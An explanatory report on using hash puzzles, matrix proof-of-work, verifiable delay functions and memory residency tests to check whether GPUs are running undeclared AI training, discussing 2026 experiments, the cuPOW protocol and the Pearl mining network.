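# Proof-of-work, delay functions and memory-bound challenges for detecting sustained GPU use

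## What would a challenge to an AI chip measure?

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. The largest models need many GPUs for a long time, so some laws and many treaty proposals limit computation or require it to be reported. A compute challenge is one way to check compliance with such a rule. An outside party, the verifier, sends a GPU a puzzle whose answer nobody could have prepared in advance, and times the reply. The party that controls the GPU, the operator, has to use some of the chip's capacity to answer. From the response time, the verifier can infer something about what else the chip was doing.

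The puzzles come from cryptography. In proof-of-work, the operator searches for an answer by trial and error, and many processors can share the search. In the classic version, a hash puzzle, the operator looks for an input whose hash, a short digital fingerprint, falls below a target number. In a matrix puzzle, each attempt is a large matrix multiplication. A delay function is a chain of steps that the chip must do one after another. A memory-bound challenge depends on how fast the chip can read a large block of stored data.

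If an agreement lets a company keep 1,000 GPUs on condition that they stay idle or do only a declared job, outsiders need a way to check that the company is complying. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the Act relies on figures developers report themselves, as did the US reporting rule revoked in 2025. Neither came with an independent technical means of checking those figures.

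### Why not read the chip's own counters?

GPUs already report their utilization, but the figure measures only how much of the time the chip is busy. *nvmlUtilization_t*, a page of NVIDIA's programming reference, defines "GPU utilization" as the percentage of time in the last sample period during which at least one program was running on the chip. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A small program running continuously on a small part of the chip therefore gives a reading of 100%, as does a training job that uses the whole chip.

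Combining several counters works better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) combined readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They state that the method depends on the operator being unable to alter the readings, substitute others on the way to the verifier, or replace the monitoring software. Current chips do not guarantee this, because an operator who controls the machine's software can return false values. Ansari notes that the counters on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, were built for debugging, and says a tamper-resistant on-chip meter still needs research. Ansari also cites an estimate that such a meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough.

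The meter might go into firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. NVIDIA's recent GPUs run only firmware that carries the company's signature (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a similar use of firmware, which would save occasional snapshots of a chip's memory for inspectors. But Shavit concedes that an operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its signature checks, so the proposal includes physically inspecting a sample of chips for signs of tampering. NVIDIA's firmware is also mostly closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to piece together how the company's security features work from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic.

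Confidential computing mostly addresses a different problem. It protects a user's data from the owner or operator of the machine, whereas a verifier wants to learn what the operator is doing. It does include attestation. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote party can check that signature against the manufacturer's. This identifies the software but doesn't track how much work the chip does afterwards. On the H100, NVIDIA states, fully activating confidential computing disables all performance counters, because an attacker could use them to spy on the protected data. According to Gu and colleagues, its guarantees exclude sophisticated physical attacks on the chip. A government or a large company might well be able to attempt such attacks.

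A verifier can also measure a chip from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a current probe on the GPU's power supply to detect short episodes of hidden training. Measuring how much computation ran this way is harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concluded that power readings alone constrain that amount only weakly, because an operator can change how much energy each operation uses.

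Challenges need neither a sensor nor a new chip, but they run on hardware the operator controls, an objection that Kimpson and colleagues raise. The objection is weaker for challenges than for counters, because the verifier can time the response and check the answer. However, the verifier cannot see which machine produced the answer.

### The parts of a GPU

A puzzle can keep one part of a GPU busy and leave another nearly free, so it matters which part it uses.

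The CUDA cores are general-purpose arithmetic units, and a data-centre chip has thousands of them. They run hashing and arithmetic on very large whole numbers. The tensor cores are specialised for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and do it far faster. For NVIDIA's A100, Kimpson and colleagues quote peak speeds of 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers for the CUDA cores and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers for the tensor cores. Most AI work runs on the tensor cores. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models.

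A GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same package as its processor. It holds working data and a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The common version of the H100 has 80 GB of HBM. PCIe connects the GPU to its host, the computer it plugs into, and to the host's main memory. NVLink connects one GPU to another. Data that crosses either link takes longer to reach the processor than data already in HBM.

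Two jobs that need the same part of the chip at the same time slow each other down. Most of the evidence in a timed answer comes from this contention. A job on the tensor cores may barely slow a puzzle that runs on the CUDA cores, unless the two also compete for a shared resource such as memory bandwidth.

### What a prompt answer shows, and what a late one suggests

Take a GPU that can do 1,000 units of some puzzle per second when it does nothing else. The verifier sends a puzzle of 48,000 units and receives the correct answer after 60 seconds. The chip needed 48 seconds' worth of its full capacity for that. At most 12 seconds' worth, or 20%, remained for any other work on the same part of the chip during that minute. In general, if the top speed is R units per second, the puzzle takes W units and the answer arrives after T seconds, then

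share left for other work ≤ 1 − W / (R × T).

A prompt answer therefore shows that some capacity went to the puzzle instead of to training a model. The limit is only as accurate as the verifier's figure for R, though. If the operator has a program that solves the puzzle 25% faster than the verifier thought possible, R is really 1,250, and the same answer leaves up to 36% of the chip's capacity for other work instead of 20%. The reasoning also assumes that the tested GPU did the work. An operator who sends the puzzle to another machine, which is known as offloading, can return a prompt answer while the tested chip does something else. The test also takes capacity away from normal work, because the puzzle has to use 80% of a chip to show that 80% of it was free.

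Now take a shorter puzzle of 10,000 units, which the same chip solves in 10 seconds when it has no other work. This time it takes 16 seconds. If the chip ran at full speed throughout, it spent 10/16 of its capacity, or 62.5%, on the puzzle and the other 37.5% on something else.

A late answer can have causes other than a competing job. If a chip takes 16 seconds instead of 10, it may have lowered its clock speed because of heat, the network may be congested, or the operator may have had the answer after 10 seconds and delayed sending it. Solving times for hash and matrix puzzles also vary at random, so an idle chip that averages 10 seconds will take 16 or more about one time in five. A verifier that receives a single late answer therefore has reason to send another challenge. A long run of late answers is much harder to explain without a competing job, provided the verifier has measured the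 chip's idle speed.

The two inferences also differ in how easily an operator can interfere with them. An operator can always delay an answer but can't produce one faster than the hardware allows, so a generous deadline leaves room to hide contention. If the limit is 20 seconds and every answer arrives at exactly 20, the verifier learns that the operator met the limit and nothing about contention. Monfared and colleagues suggest padding or random delays to stop response times from leaking details of an operator's private workloads, but the same padding would hide the competing job that the verifier is looking for.

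### Sustained use and brief bursts

Sustained use means that a chip spends a large share of its time on other work over days or weeks. Rules on large-scale training mainly concern this kind of use. Shavit describes training runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. He estimates that training PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, would take about 29,600 days on one H100 running at its theoretical top speed, or about a month on roughly 1,000 of them.

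Brief bursts last seconds or minutes; the hidden episodes in Kimpson's recordings ran from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. If a verifier sends a very short challenge about once a minute, at random moments, a 5-second burst has about a one in twelve chance of coinciding with a challenge. A job that fills half of the chip's time for a whole day will coincide with about 720 of the day's 1,440 challenges. Occasional challenges can therefore miss almost any particular burst and still have many chances to detect sustained use. Splitting a long job into bursts doesn't help the operator much, because running for five seconds in every minute uses only a twelfth of a chip's time, so the job needs twelve times as many chips or takes twelve times as long.

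The operator sees each challenge arrive and may be able to pause the other job while the GPU answers. If a 10-second challenge arrives every minute, the other job loses only a sixth of the chip's time and runs undetected for the rest, while every answer is still prompt. A prompt answer covers only the seconds the chip spent computing it. Extending the conclusion to the gaps requires either challenges that fill most of the time or some reason the operator cannot clear the chip quickly. One such reason is that a large block of data moved out of GPU memory takes time to bring back.

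### The 2026 experiments

The most direct evidence on how these challenges behave comes from Monfared and colleagues, who tested hash puzzles, matrix puzzles, delay functions and a residency test. The residency test times hashing over a large stored dataset, to learn whether the data is in the GPU's own memory. They describe four settings, which differ in what the verifier can trust:

- **Untrusted host and untrusted GPU.** The operator may have modified the software and firmware of both. This is the hardest setting and the one that motivates the work.
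- **Protected program on the host, untrusted GPU.** A hardware-isolated area of the host can generate the random numbers and log the replies reliably. It cannot ensure that the GPU behaves correctly.
- **Confidential computing on both.** Workloads stay private, but the verifier still has no guaranteed account of how much of the chip they use.
- **Trusted host, untrusted GPU.** The host is tamper-resistant or locked to approved software, and issues the challenges itself.

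In each round of the continuous test, the verifier draws a random value, called a salt, builds one or more puzzles from it, starts a timer and sends the batch. The GPU works on the puzzles in parallel and combines the results into a single hash. The verifier checks the reply, stops the timer and subtracts an allowance for network delay. After a set number of rounds, it compares the average time with a threshold, which is 1 divided by the lowest acceptable solving rate. If the operator has to solve six puzzles a minute, the average must not exceed 10 seconds. The single hash keeps the reply small, but a working system would have to send more, because the paper's checks for delay functions need the outputs and their proofs, and its checks for matrix puzzles need the finished matrix.

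Hash puzzles, matrix puzzles and delay functions follow this continuous pattern. The residency test instead runs at random times, with waits of up to two minutes in the experiments.

That procedure's acceptance rule depends on answers arriving promptly. The contention experiments mostly measure how much answer times shift when a language model runs on the same GPU. For the hash puzzle, the model is described as doing inference (answering prompts), and none of the contention tests is described as a training run. The tests also used two quite different chips.

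| Challenge | Test chip | Part it mainly loads | Models run alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | T4 | CUDA cores and memory | TinyLlama (about 2 GB), Qwen2.5-7B (about 9 GB) |
| Delay function | T4 | CUDA cores | The same two, and a Llama-2 model (about 12 GB) |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | Tensor cores | Language models of several sizes |
| Residency test | H100 | HBM | Language models up to Qwen2.5-72B, too large for the chip's memory |

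The T4 is an older and much smaller card than the H100, so the timing results are not directly comparable. When competing jobs affect a delay function on a T4 and a matrix puzzle on an H100 differently, the data can't show how much of the difference comes from the puzzle, the chip or the job, because all three changed.

For the hash and delay tests, a program on the host issued the puzzles and measured response times with CUDA events, which are time stamps that the GPU records. The timing therefore relies on the host and the GPU, both of which the operator controls in the hardest setting. The residency test, however, included a version with remote execution, which is closer to what an outside verifier would face.

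Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators of use and do not claim that they are proofs or that they withstand every adversary. They leave formal thresholds for particular hardware to future work and report no rates of false alarms or missed detections. Their data can show that a GPU with a competing job tends to answer later than one without, but a verifier could not work out from the data how often an accusation based on a late answer would be wrong.

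## How do hash and matrix puzzles measure parallel effort?

Nobody knows a way to predict a hash without computing it. To solve a hash puzzle, the operator therefore has to try one input x after another, each combined with the verifier's random salt, until it finds one for which

H(salt, x) < target.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p attempts on average. Halving the target halves p and doubles the expected work. The verifier needs only one hash to check the answer, however long the search took.

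*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) traces proof of work to a 1992 paper on junk mail by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor. They wanted each sender to compute a moderately hard function before an email would go through, which takes little computation for one message but a great deal for a million. In 1997 Adam Back's Hashcash made the function a search for a hash that starts with a set number of zeros, and Bitcoin later used the same kind of search to secure its network.

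Fresh salts stop the operator from solving puzzles in advance. Suppose a GPU finds a solution every 10 seconds and the operator knows tomorrow's salts. In eight idle hours overnight, the chip can stockpile about 2,880 solutions, enough to answer a puzzle every 10 seconds throughout the next eight-hour working day while it trains a model. Monfared and colleagues therefore have the verifier draw each salt from a hardware random number generator, add a trusted timestamp, and issue a new salt as soon as a valid solution arrives. Each GPU also needs its own salt, since otherwise the operator could submit one chip's solution for every GPU in the data centre.

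### Why solving times vary

Each attempt is like a lottery ticket that wins with probability p, whatever happened to the tickets before it. A chip that computes R hashes per second makes R × t attempts in t seconds. The chance that all of them fail is

(1 − p)^(R × t) ≈ e^(−R × p × t),

and the approximation is very close when p is small. This is an exponential distribution with rate R × p, so the average solving time is 1/(R × p).

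The average time to solve a hash puzzle of a given difficulty depends only on the total hash rate. A thousand threads that each compute one hash per second are as fast, on average, as one thread that computes a thousand, because they try different inputs and the first success ends the search. Likewise, ten GPUs working on the same puzzle are ten times as fast as one. The average solving time therefore measures how much hashing was done in parallel, but not where it was done.

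If a chip computes 1,000 hashes per second and one input in 10,000 meets the target, the average solving time is 10 seconds. However, about one answer in ten arrives within the first second, and one in twenty takes more than 30 seconds.

Exponential waiting times are also memoryless. If the chip has searched for 30 seconds without success, the expected remaining wait is still 10 seconds, because 30,000 failed attempts don't change the odds of the next one. The chance of waiting at least t more seconds after s unsuccessful seconds is e^(−Rp(s + t)) / e^(−Rps) = e^(−Rpt), which does not depend on s.

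This makes the search easy to interrupt. An operator who suspends it for 20 seconds to run something else loses only those 20 seconds, because there is no half-finished computation to save and reload. The verifier gets the answer 20 seconds later, but an otherwise idle chip takes more than 20 seconds about one time in seven, so one such delay looks like bad luck.

The limit on spare capacity, 1 − W / (R × T), assumes that a puzzle takes a known amount of work, W. The work in a hash puzzle is random, since the operator may succeed on the first attempt or the fifty-thousandth. The limit therefore holds only for averages over many puzzles, and Monfared and colleagues recommend basing each decision on about 20 solutions or more. A competing job that takes 37.5% of the chip's capacity still raises the average solution time from 10 seconds to 16. But 37% of answers from an idle chip take longer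 than 10 seconds, compared with 54% from a busy one, so a single answer time is weak evidence of whether the chip is busy.

### The hash puzzle on a T4

Bitcoin's hash function needs very little memory, and specialised mining chips compute it far faster than a GPU can. Monfared and colleagues instead used Argon2id, a memory-hard function, which is hard to compute without a sizeable block of memory. They ran the search on a T4 GPU, giving each thread 1 MB and having it make a single pass over that memory.

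Across 1,000 solutions, the solving times followed an exponential distribution, with many quick answers and a long tail of slow ones. The average time grew in proportion to the difficulty of the target. Both results follow mathematically if the hash is random enough and the chip's speed is steady, so these tests mainly confirm that the program worked as intended.

The contention test is more informative for a verifier. Monfared and colleagues timed the puzzle running alone, alongside TinyLlama, and alongside the larger Qwen2.5-7B. TinyLlama delayed the answers moderately, and Qwen2.5-7B delayed them more. In their discussion, they rank the three cases but give no percentages.

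The cause of the delay is also unclear. The larger model does more arithmetic and reads more data, but it also takes up more memory. A T4 has 16 GB, so about 16,000 one-megabyte attempts fit on an empty card, and at most about 7,000 fit alongside Qwen2.5-7B, which takes up 9 GB. If the puzzle program runs as many attempts at once as free memory allows, even an idle model could slow it down. Timing the puzzle with the model loaded but idle would be a simple test of this.

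The difficulty setting is also uncertain. The charts give it as 2^13, or about 8,200 attempts per solution, but the list of experimental parameters gives about one valid hash in 2^24 attempts, or 16.8 million. The smaller figure fits better with a test of 1,000 solutions. Each attempt fills 1 MB, so 2^24 attempts write about 17.6 trillion bytes. A T4's memory moves at most roughly 320 billion bytes a second, so writing them would take at least 55 seconds per solution, or 15 hours for 1,000 solutions. At 2^13, the same minimum is about 0.03 seconds per solution. A verifier would need to know which figure is right before basing a deadline on these results.

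### Moving the search to the tensor cores

A hash puzzle hardly uses the tensor cores, so an operator could try to answer puzzles on the CUDA cores while training a model on the tensor cores. The two jobs would interfere somewhat, because training also needs the CUDA cores for the steps between matrix multiplications. But the amount of interference depends on the programs, and an operator trying to hide the training would choose a program that interferes as little as possible.

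The matrix puzzle puts the main work on the tensor cores instead. Monfared and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random seed, and the operator hashes it to get a starting value.
2. The operator's program expands that value into two pseudorandom matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns.
3. The tensor cores compute the product C = A × B.
4. The program hashes the seed, the current value and the whole of C together. If the result is below the target, the search is over. If not, the program hashes the current value to get the next one and returns to step 2.

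The operator sends back C and the number of the successful attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−d), the search takes 2^d multiplications on average, and the solving times are again exponentially distributed. Because A and B come from the seed, the operator can't choose matrices that are easy to multiply.

Each of these attempts takes much more computation than a hash. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. For n = 32,768, the size in the H100 tests, that is about 70 trillion operations, which take about 0.07 seconds at the chip's top speed of nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The contention test used a difficulty of 10. If that number is the d in the formula, an average solution takes 1,024 multiplications and more than a minute. Some of that time goes to work the tensor cores don't do, because each attempt also requires generating two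 billion pseudorandom numbers and hashing a matrix of several gigabytes.

### Checking a product without redoing it

The verifier can check C with an algorithm that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, which takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication. The verifier picks a random column r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. The two columns always match if C is correct, and they differ for at least half of all possible choices of r if C is wrong. For example, a single wrong entry in the seventh column of C is detected whenever the seventh entry of r is 1.

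Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, each with a new r, so a wrong matrix passes with a probability of at most (1/2)^5, or 1/32. This is a weak check on one answer but a strong one over a series, because an operator who faked ten in a row would escape detection about once in 10^15 tries. Extra rounds add little computation, since five rounds at n = 32,768 take about 1/2,200 as many multiplications as computing the product. The verifier still has to regenerate A and B and hash the returned matrix, so it needs plenty of memory, though not necessarily a GPU.

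Returning the matrix is more awkward because of its size. With n = 32,768, C has about 1.07 billion entries. The tensor cores add up their results in 32-bit precision, so each entry takes 4 bytes and the operator has to send 4.3 GB. That takes 3.4 seconds over a 10-gigabit network link and 34 seconds over a 1-gigabit link. If the verifier stops its timer when the last byte arrives, changes in network speed could hide or mimic a slowdown on the chip. The operator could instead immediately send the short hash of C, which would stop the timer and commit the operator to that matrix, and send the matrix afterwards.

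Rounding causes a more serious problem. GPUs round floating-point results, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds the numbers, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when the operator has done everything correctly. Monfared and colleagues suggest either accepting any difference below a small tolerance or doing the arithmetic modulo a large prime, where results are exact.

The tolerance leaves a loophole. An operator could multiply one pair of matrices, then repeatedly change the last digit of one entry in C and rehash the matrix. Each change gives another chance of a hash below the target, and the altered matrix is still close enough to pass the check. If the altered entry is the last one, the program has to rehash only the end of the matrix, which takes a tiny fraction of the time a multiplication does. The operator could then solve the puzzle with one multiplication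 instead of a thousand. Exact arithmetic closes the loophole because any changed entry is wrong, and each round of the check has at least an even chance of detecting it. Tensor cores aren't built for arithmetic modulo a large prime, but they can multiply small whole numbers exactly.

### The matrix puzzle on an H100

Monfared and colleagues found that the matrix puzzle's solving times were exponentially distributed at two difficulty levels on an H100 running no other job. When they ran language models alongside it, the puzzle took longer to solve, and larger models caused longer delays. They conclude that the puzzle can measure tensor-core activity separately from CUDA-core activity.

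The results don't establish that. A larger model uses the tensor cores more, but it also uses more memory and bandwidth, and Monfared and colleagues name shared memory as part of the cause. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed a competing job that loads the CUDA cores and memory but doesn't use the tensor cores.

Inference is also an imperfect stand-in for training. A GPU generating text for a few users at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, which leaves its tensor cores partly idle. Training processes data in large batches and keeps the tensor cores much busier, so a training run would probably slow the matrix puzzle more than these models did and be easier to detect.

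### Building the proof into ordinary work

The products in a matrix puzzle have no further use, so computing them wastes the operator's chip time. Komargodski and colleagues designed a protocol called cuPOW that produces proofs of work from matrix multiplications the operator wants to do anyway, such as those in a language model.

In a basic matrix puzzle, an operator picks two matrices, A and B, and hashes their product. The operator can cheat by picking matrices full of zeros. To prevent this, the protocol derives two random noise matrices, E and F, from a hash of the seed, A and B, and requires the product (A + E) × (B + F), which is hard to compute whatever A and B are. But an operator who wants the real product A × B must also remove the noise. This takes two more full multiplications, so an honest operator would do three times the work of one who only wants the proof.

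cuPOW makes the noise cheap to remove. It builds E by multiplying a tall, thin matrix of n rows and r columns by a short, wide one of r rows and n columns, with r much smaller than n, and it builds F the same way. Removing noise of this kind takes on the order of n²r operations instead of n³. Unfortunately the zeros trick now works again, because an operator with A = B = 0 only has to multiply E by F, and that is cheap too.

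The last repair is to hash the intermediate results instead of the final product. A GPU multiplies large matrices in small blocks and adds each block's product to a running total. With n = 32,768 and blocks of 64 × 64, this produces 512³, or about 134 million, intermediate totals. Each new total depends on one block of A + E and one block of B + F, and each of these blocks looks random by itself, so an operator who starts with all-zero matrices still has to multiply the blocks. To save memory, a practical version can hash each total separately and count it as a separate lottery ticket, so larger multiplications earn more tickets.

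The security of cuPOW rests on a conjecture. Each block looks random by itself, but the blocks are related because E and F contain far fewer independent numbers than entries. Someone might use those relations to compute all the totals faster. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that this would require solving a large system of linear equations, which they expect to be as hard as multiplying the matrices directly. Their argument is reasonable, but cryptographers have spent much less time attacking this problem than standard hash functions. If the conjecture is false, a verifier would be in the same position as one who had underestimated R.

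In theory, cuPOW's overhead becomes negligible as the matrices grow. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in a later paper also titled *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, measured it for five matrix shapes from two large language models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Their program took 8% to 34% longer than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, with the lowest overhead on the largest multiplication. It was faster than the routine in vLLM, a widely used inference program, for two of the shapes. All the tests used 8-bit integers. Developers mostly train models in floating point, and Komargodski and Weinstein list a version that copes with floating-point rounding as an open problem.

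Capacity used for a hash puzzle can't be used for training, but a forbidden training run could itself produce cuPOW proofs. These proofs therefore give a verifier little evidence that chips are idle or doing only a declared job. They do show roughly how much matrix multiplication took place. In its basic form, a proof also includes the matrices A and B, which the verifier could examine for signs of a real model. However, the operator could hide them with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

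### The Pearl network

Pearl is a cryptocurrency that runs cuPOW on a large scale. Its network went live on 27 April 2026, according to *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* (方, 2026). Omri Weinstein, one of cuPOW's designers, is co-founder and chief executive of Pearl Research Labs, the company behind Pearl. The most detailed outside study is *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026), which uses measurements from May and was published in June.

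Basu wrote a mining program that multiplies random matrices and runs no AI model. A mining pool, which combines the work of many miners, accepted 44 of its results. Basu points out that the protocol allows random matrices. Pearl's software checks that the entries lie between −64 and 64 and that the miner did the multiplication correctly, but not where the matrices came from. This doesn't matter to a verifier who only wants proof of effort, because Basu's program did the multiplications. Basu didn't try to earn rewards without doing them, so the study doesn't test the security conjecture.

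Examining the matrices wouldn't reliably reveal their origin. Basu compared uniformly random numbers with simulated model weights, using kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. The random numbers scored 1.79 and the simulated weights 3.33, a clear difference. But the random numbers' score rose to 2.97 when Basu drew them from a bell curve instead, which takes almost no extra computation. A finer test might still detect the difference, but a determined miner could then imitate real weights more closely.

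Pearl's total speed at the time equalled that of about 320,000 RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card from 2020. Basu estimates that the network drew 112 MW, which works out to 350 watts per RTX 3090, the card's rated power. Newer cards do more work per watt, so the real network probably had fewer cards and used less power.

Basu concludes that all this produced "zero useful AI computation". The evidence comes mostly from the dominant mining program, alpha-miner. Basu found 4,803 pieces of text in it related to mining and none related to AI software, but concedes that a developer can strip or disguise such text. While mining, the program kept GPUs 95–100% busy but used less than 30% of their memory bandwidth, whereas running a language model would use much more. Basu also analysed 8,012 machines, all in one pool with about 21% of the network's speed, so "zero" is an extrapolation for the rest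 of the network. 方 writes more cautiously that early analyses found most of the computing power going to unpaid work. Miners have a motive to leave AI out, since Basu estimates that running a model alongside would slow their mining by 10–30%.

Mining took up only 2.7–3.7 GB of memory, and an RTX 3090 has 24 GB. A matrix puzzle can therefore use nearly all of a chip's arithmetic capacity and still leave room for a sizeable model to stay in memory, ready to resume when the puzzle ends.

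Basu also links Pearl to a 38% rise in rental prices for cheaper GPUs on vast.ai, a rental marketplace, where the share of those GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94%. The timing supports only part of this link, because Basu dates Pearl's launch to about March and credits it with an early rise in use, but the network didn't start until late April. The sharper jump after the public release of alpha-miner on 15 May is better evidence of Pearl's effect.

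Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* covered the study in June and quoted no reply from Pearl or its partner Together AI, a cloud company. Weinstein's statement that Pearl "changes the unit economics of AI" predates the study. It comes from the partnership announcement of 15 May, reported in Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026). Together AI does sell real inference under the Pearl name, at more than 25% below its usual price. Basu answers that Together AI's own GPUs do this inference, that mining revenue pays for the discount, and that the miners contribute no inference. Komargodski and Weinstein's paper came out two months after the study, doesn't cite it, and still describes the protocol as truly useful. In December, Edubourse's *Pearl (PEARL)* (2026), a profile on an investment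 site, mentioned announced updates to close the gap but gave no details.

Basu's program also ran on hardware from several makers, although Tom's Hardware had reported in the spring that only NVIDIA cards could mine Pearl. A tile is a block of the matrix product that counts as one attempt, and a share is a result good enough to submit.

| Hardware | Tiles per second | Average time per share |
|---|---|---|
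| AMD MI300X (data-centre GPU) | 10,600,000 | 39 seconds |
| NVIDIA RTX 3090 (consumer GPU) | 2,850,000 | 2.4 minutes |
| Apple M2 (laptop and desktop chip) | 21,693 | 5.3 hours |
| AMD EPYC (server CPU, 8 cores) | 1,283 | 3.7 days |

On the same RTX 3090, alpha-miner ran at 3,290,000 tiles per second, about 15% faster than Basu's program. A verifier who had used Basu's program to set R would therefore have underestimated the chip's speed, and an operator running alpha-miner could have used the spare capacity for other work. The CPU figure comes from a simple program, and better code would raise it but is unlikely to close the 2,200-fold gap with the RTX 3090. A deadline based on the RTX 3090's speed would rule out the CPU and the M2 but not the MI300X, which could answer challenges meant for three such cards at once.

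## How does a delay function measure sequential computation?

Ten GPUs solve a hash puzzle ten times as fast as one, and the solving time depends on luck. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted to encrypt a message, such as a sealed auction bid, so that nobody could read it before a chosen date. If readers had to find the key by trial and error, one with many computers would find it early, and a lucky one might too. Rivest and colleagues therefore replaced the search with a chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.

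The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes to get a number N, and picks a starting number g and a number of steps T. (T counts steps here, not seconds.) The solver squares g, divides by N and keeps the remainder, then squares that remainder, and so on T times. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the answer is

y = g^(2^T) mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N.

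With N = 253 (11 × 23), g = 3 and T = 10, the successive remainders are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, 108 and 26, so y = 26. A second computer would not help the solver, who can't square 236 before getting it from 81².

Anyone who knows the factors of N can take a shortcut by computing φ(N) = (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. By Euler's theorem, 3^220 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 253, so the exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by 220. The exponent 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 144, and 3^144 mod 253 is again 26.

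With ten steps, the shortcut saves almost no work. With T = 2^20, or 1,048,576 steps, the exponent 2^T has over 315,000 digits, but its remainder after division by 220 is 196. Finding that remainder takes 20 squarings. Computing 3^196 takes seven more squarings and two multiplications, and gives y = 179. If N has 2,048 bits (617 digits), a common size in cryptography, the shortcut takes about 3,000 multiplications instead of a million squarings. Without the factors, computing φ(N) is as hard as factoring N.

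### Proving the answer

Someone who doesn't know the factors can check a time-lock puzzle's answer y only by repeating the whole chain. A verifiable delay function (VDF) adds a proof that anyone can check quickly. In *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation* (2024), Boneh, Bünz and Fisch restate the definition they introduced with Joseph Bonneau in 2018. An honest solver must be able to produce the answer and its proof in little more than T steps. It must be impossible to get the answer in fewer than T steps, even with a very large number of processors and time to prepare before the input arrives. Only one answer may pass the check for each input, and checking must stay fast however long the chain is.

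Monfared and colleagues use a proof that Benjamin Wesolowski designed. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The operator computes y and sends it.
2. The verifier picks a large random prime q and sends it back.
3. The operator divides 2^T by q, which gives a quotient k and a remainder r, and sends π = g^k mod N.
4. The verifier computes r and checks that π^q × g^r = y, again keeping only remainders after division by N.

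An honest answer passes because π^q × g^r = g^(kq + r) = g^(2^T). In the toy example with q = 7, dividing 1,024 by 7 gives a quotient of 146 and a remainder of 2. Then π = 3^146 mod 253 = 234, and 234^7 × 3^2 mod 253 = 26, the expected result. With a 256-bit prime, the check takes several hundred multiplications for a chain of almost any length.

The operator must choose y before learning q. Otherwise the operator could pick any π, compute π^q × g^r, and present the result as y without doing the squarings. In Monfared and colleagues' version, both sides derive q from a hash of the inputs and y, so nobody has to send q, and changing y also changes q.

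Boneh and colleagues found that a prime derived this way needs about 256 bits. With 128 bits, a cheater can keep altering the answer until the hash gives one of a prepared set of primes, which takes about 2^64 operations. An honest chain of 2^20 squarings takes far less work, so the attack wouldn't help an operator who has to answer a short challenge, but using longer primes adds little computation.

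Computing the proof π takes more work than checking it. It requires about T further multiplications, nearly as much work as computing the chain itself. Spare processors can share this work, but a fully occupied GPU has none.

Krzysztof Pietrzak's alternative proof takes much less work to make. The operator sends the value halfway along the chain, and the claims about the two halves are combined, using a random number, into one claim about a chain half as long. This repeats until one step is left. *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* (Pietrzak, 2018) says that making the proof is 8,000 times faster than solving the puzzle for chains of up to 2^40 steps. The advantage is smaller for 2^20 steps but still large. Monfared and colleagues preferred Wesolowski's proof partly for its small size, but both proofs are tiny compared with the 4.3 GB matrix in their matrix puzzle.

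| How to check a chain of 2^20 steps (2,048-bit N) | Extra work for the operator | Data sent per chain | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | None | None beyond one hash for the whole batch | Anyone who knows the factors |
| Wesolowski's proof | About a million multiplications | 512 bytes | Anyone |
| Pietrzak's proof | A small fraction of that | About 5 KB | Anyone |

### Who may know the factors?

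A verifier who made N doesn't need a proof. It can compute every answer by the shortcut, hash them together, and compare the result with the single hash the operator returned. For 256 chains this takes under 800,000 multiplications, which is less work than one chain of 2^20 squarings. The operator sends a few dozen bytes and uses no capacity on proofs. Two governments that inspect each other's chips could use this method if each makes the N for the challenges the other must answer.

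The arrangement fails when several parties who distrust one another have to accept the same verdict. Suppose one of twenty treaty members makes N. If that government says an operator's answer was wrong, the other nineteen cannot quickly check. The government could also pass the factors to a friendly operator, or use them to answer challenges to its own chips. The others therefore need proofs they can check quickly, and an N whose factors nobody knows.

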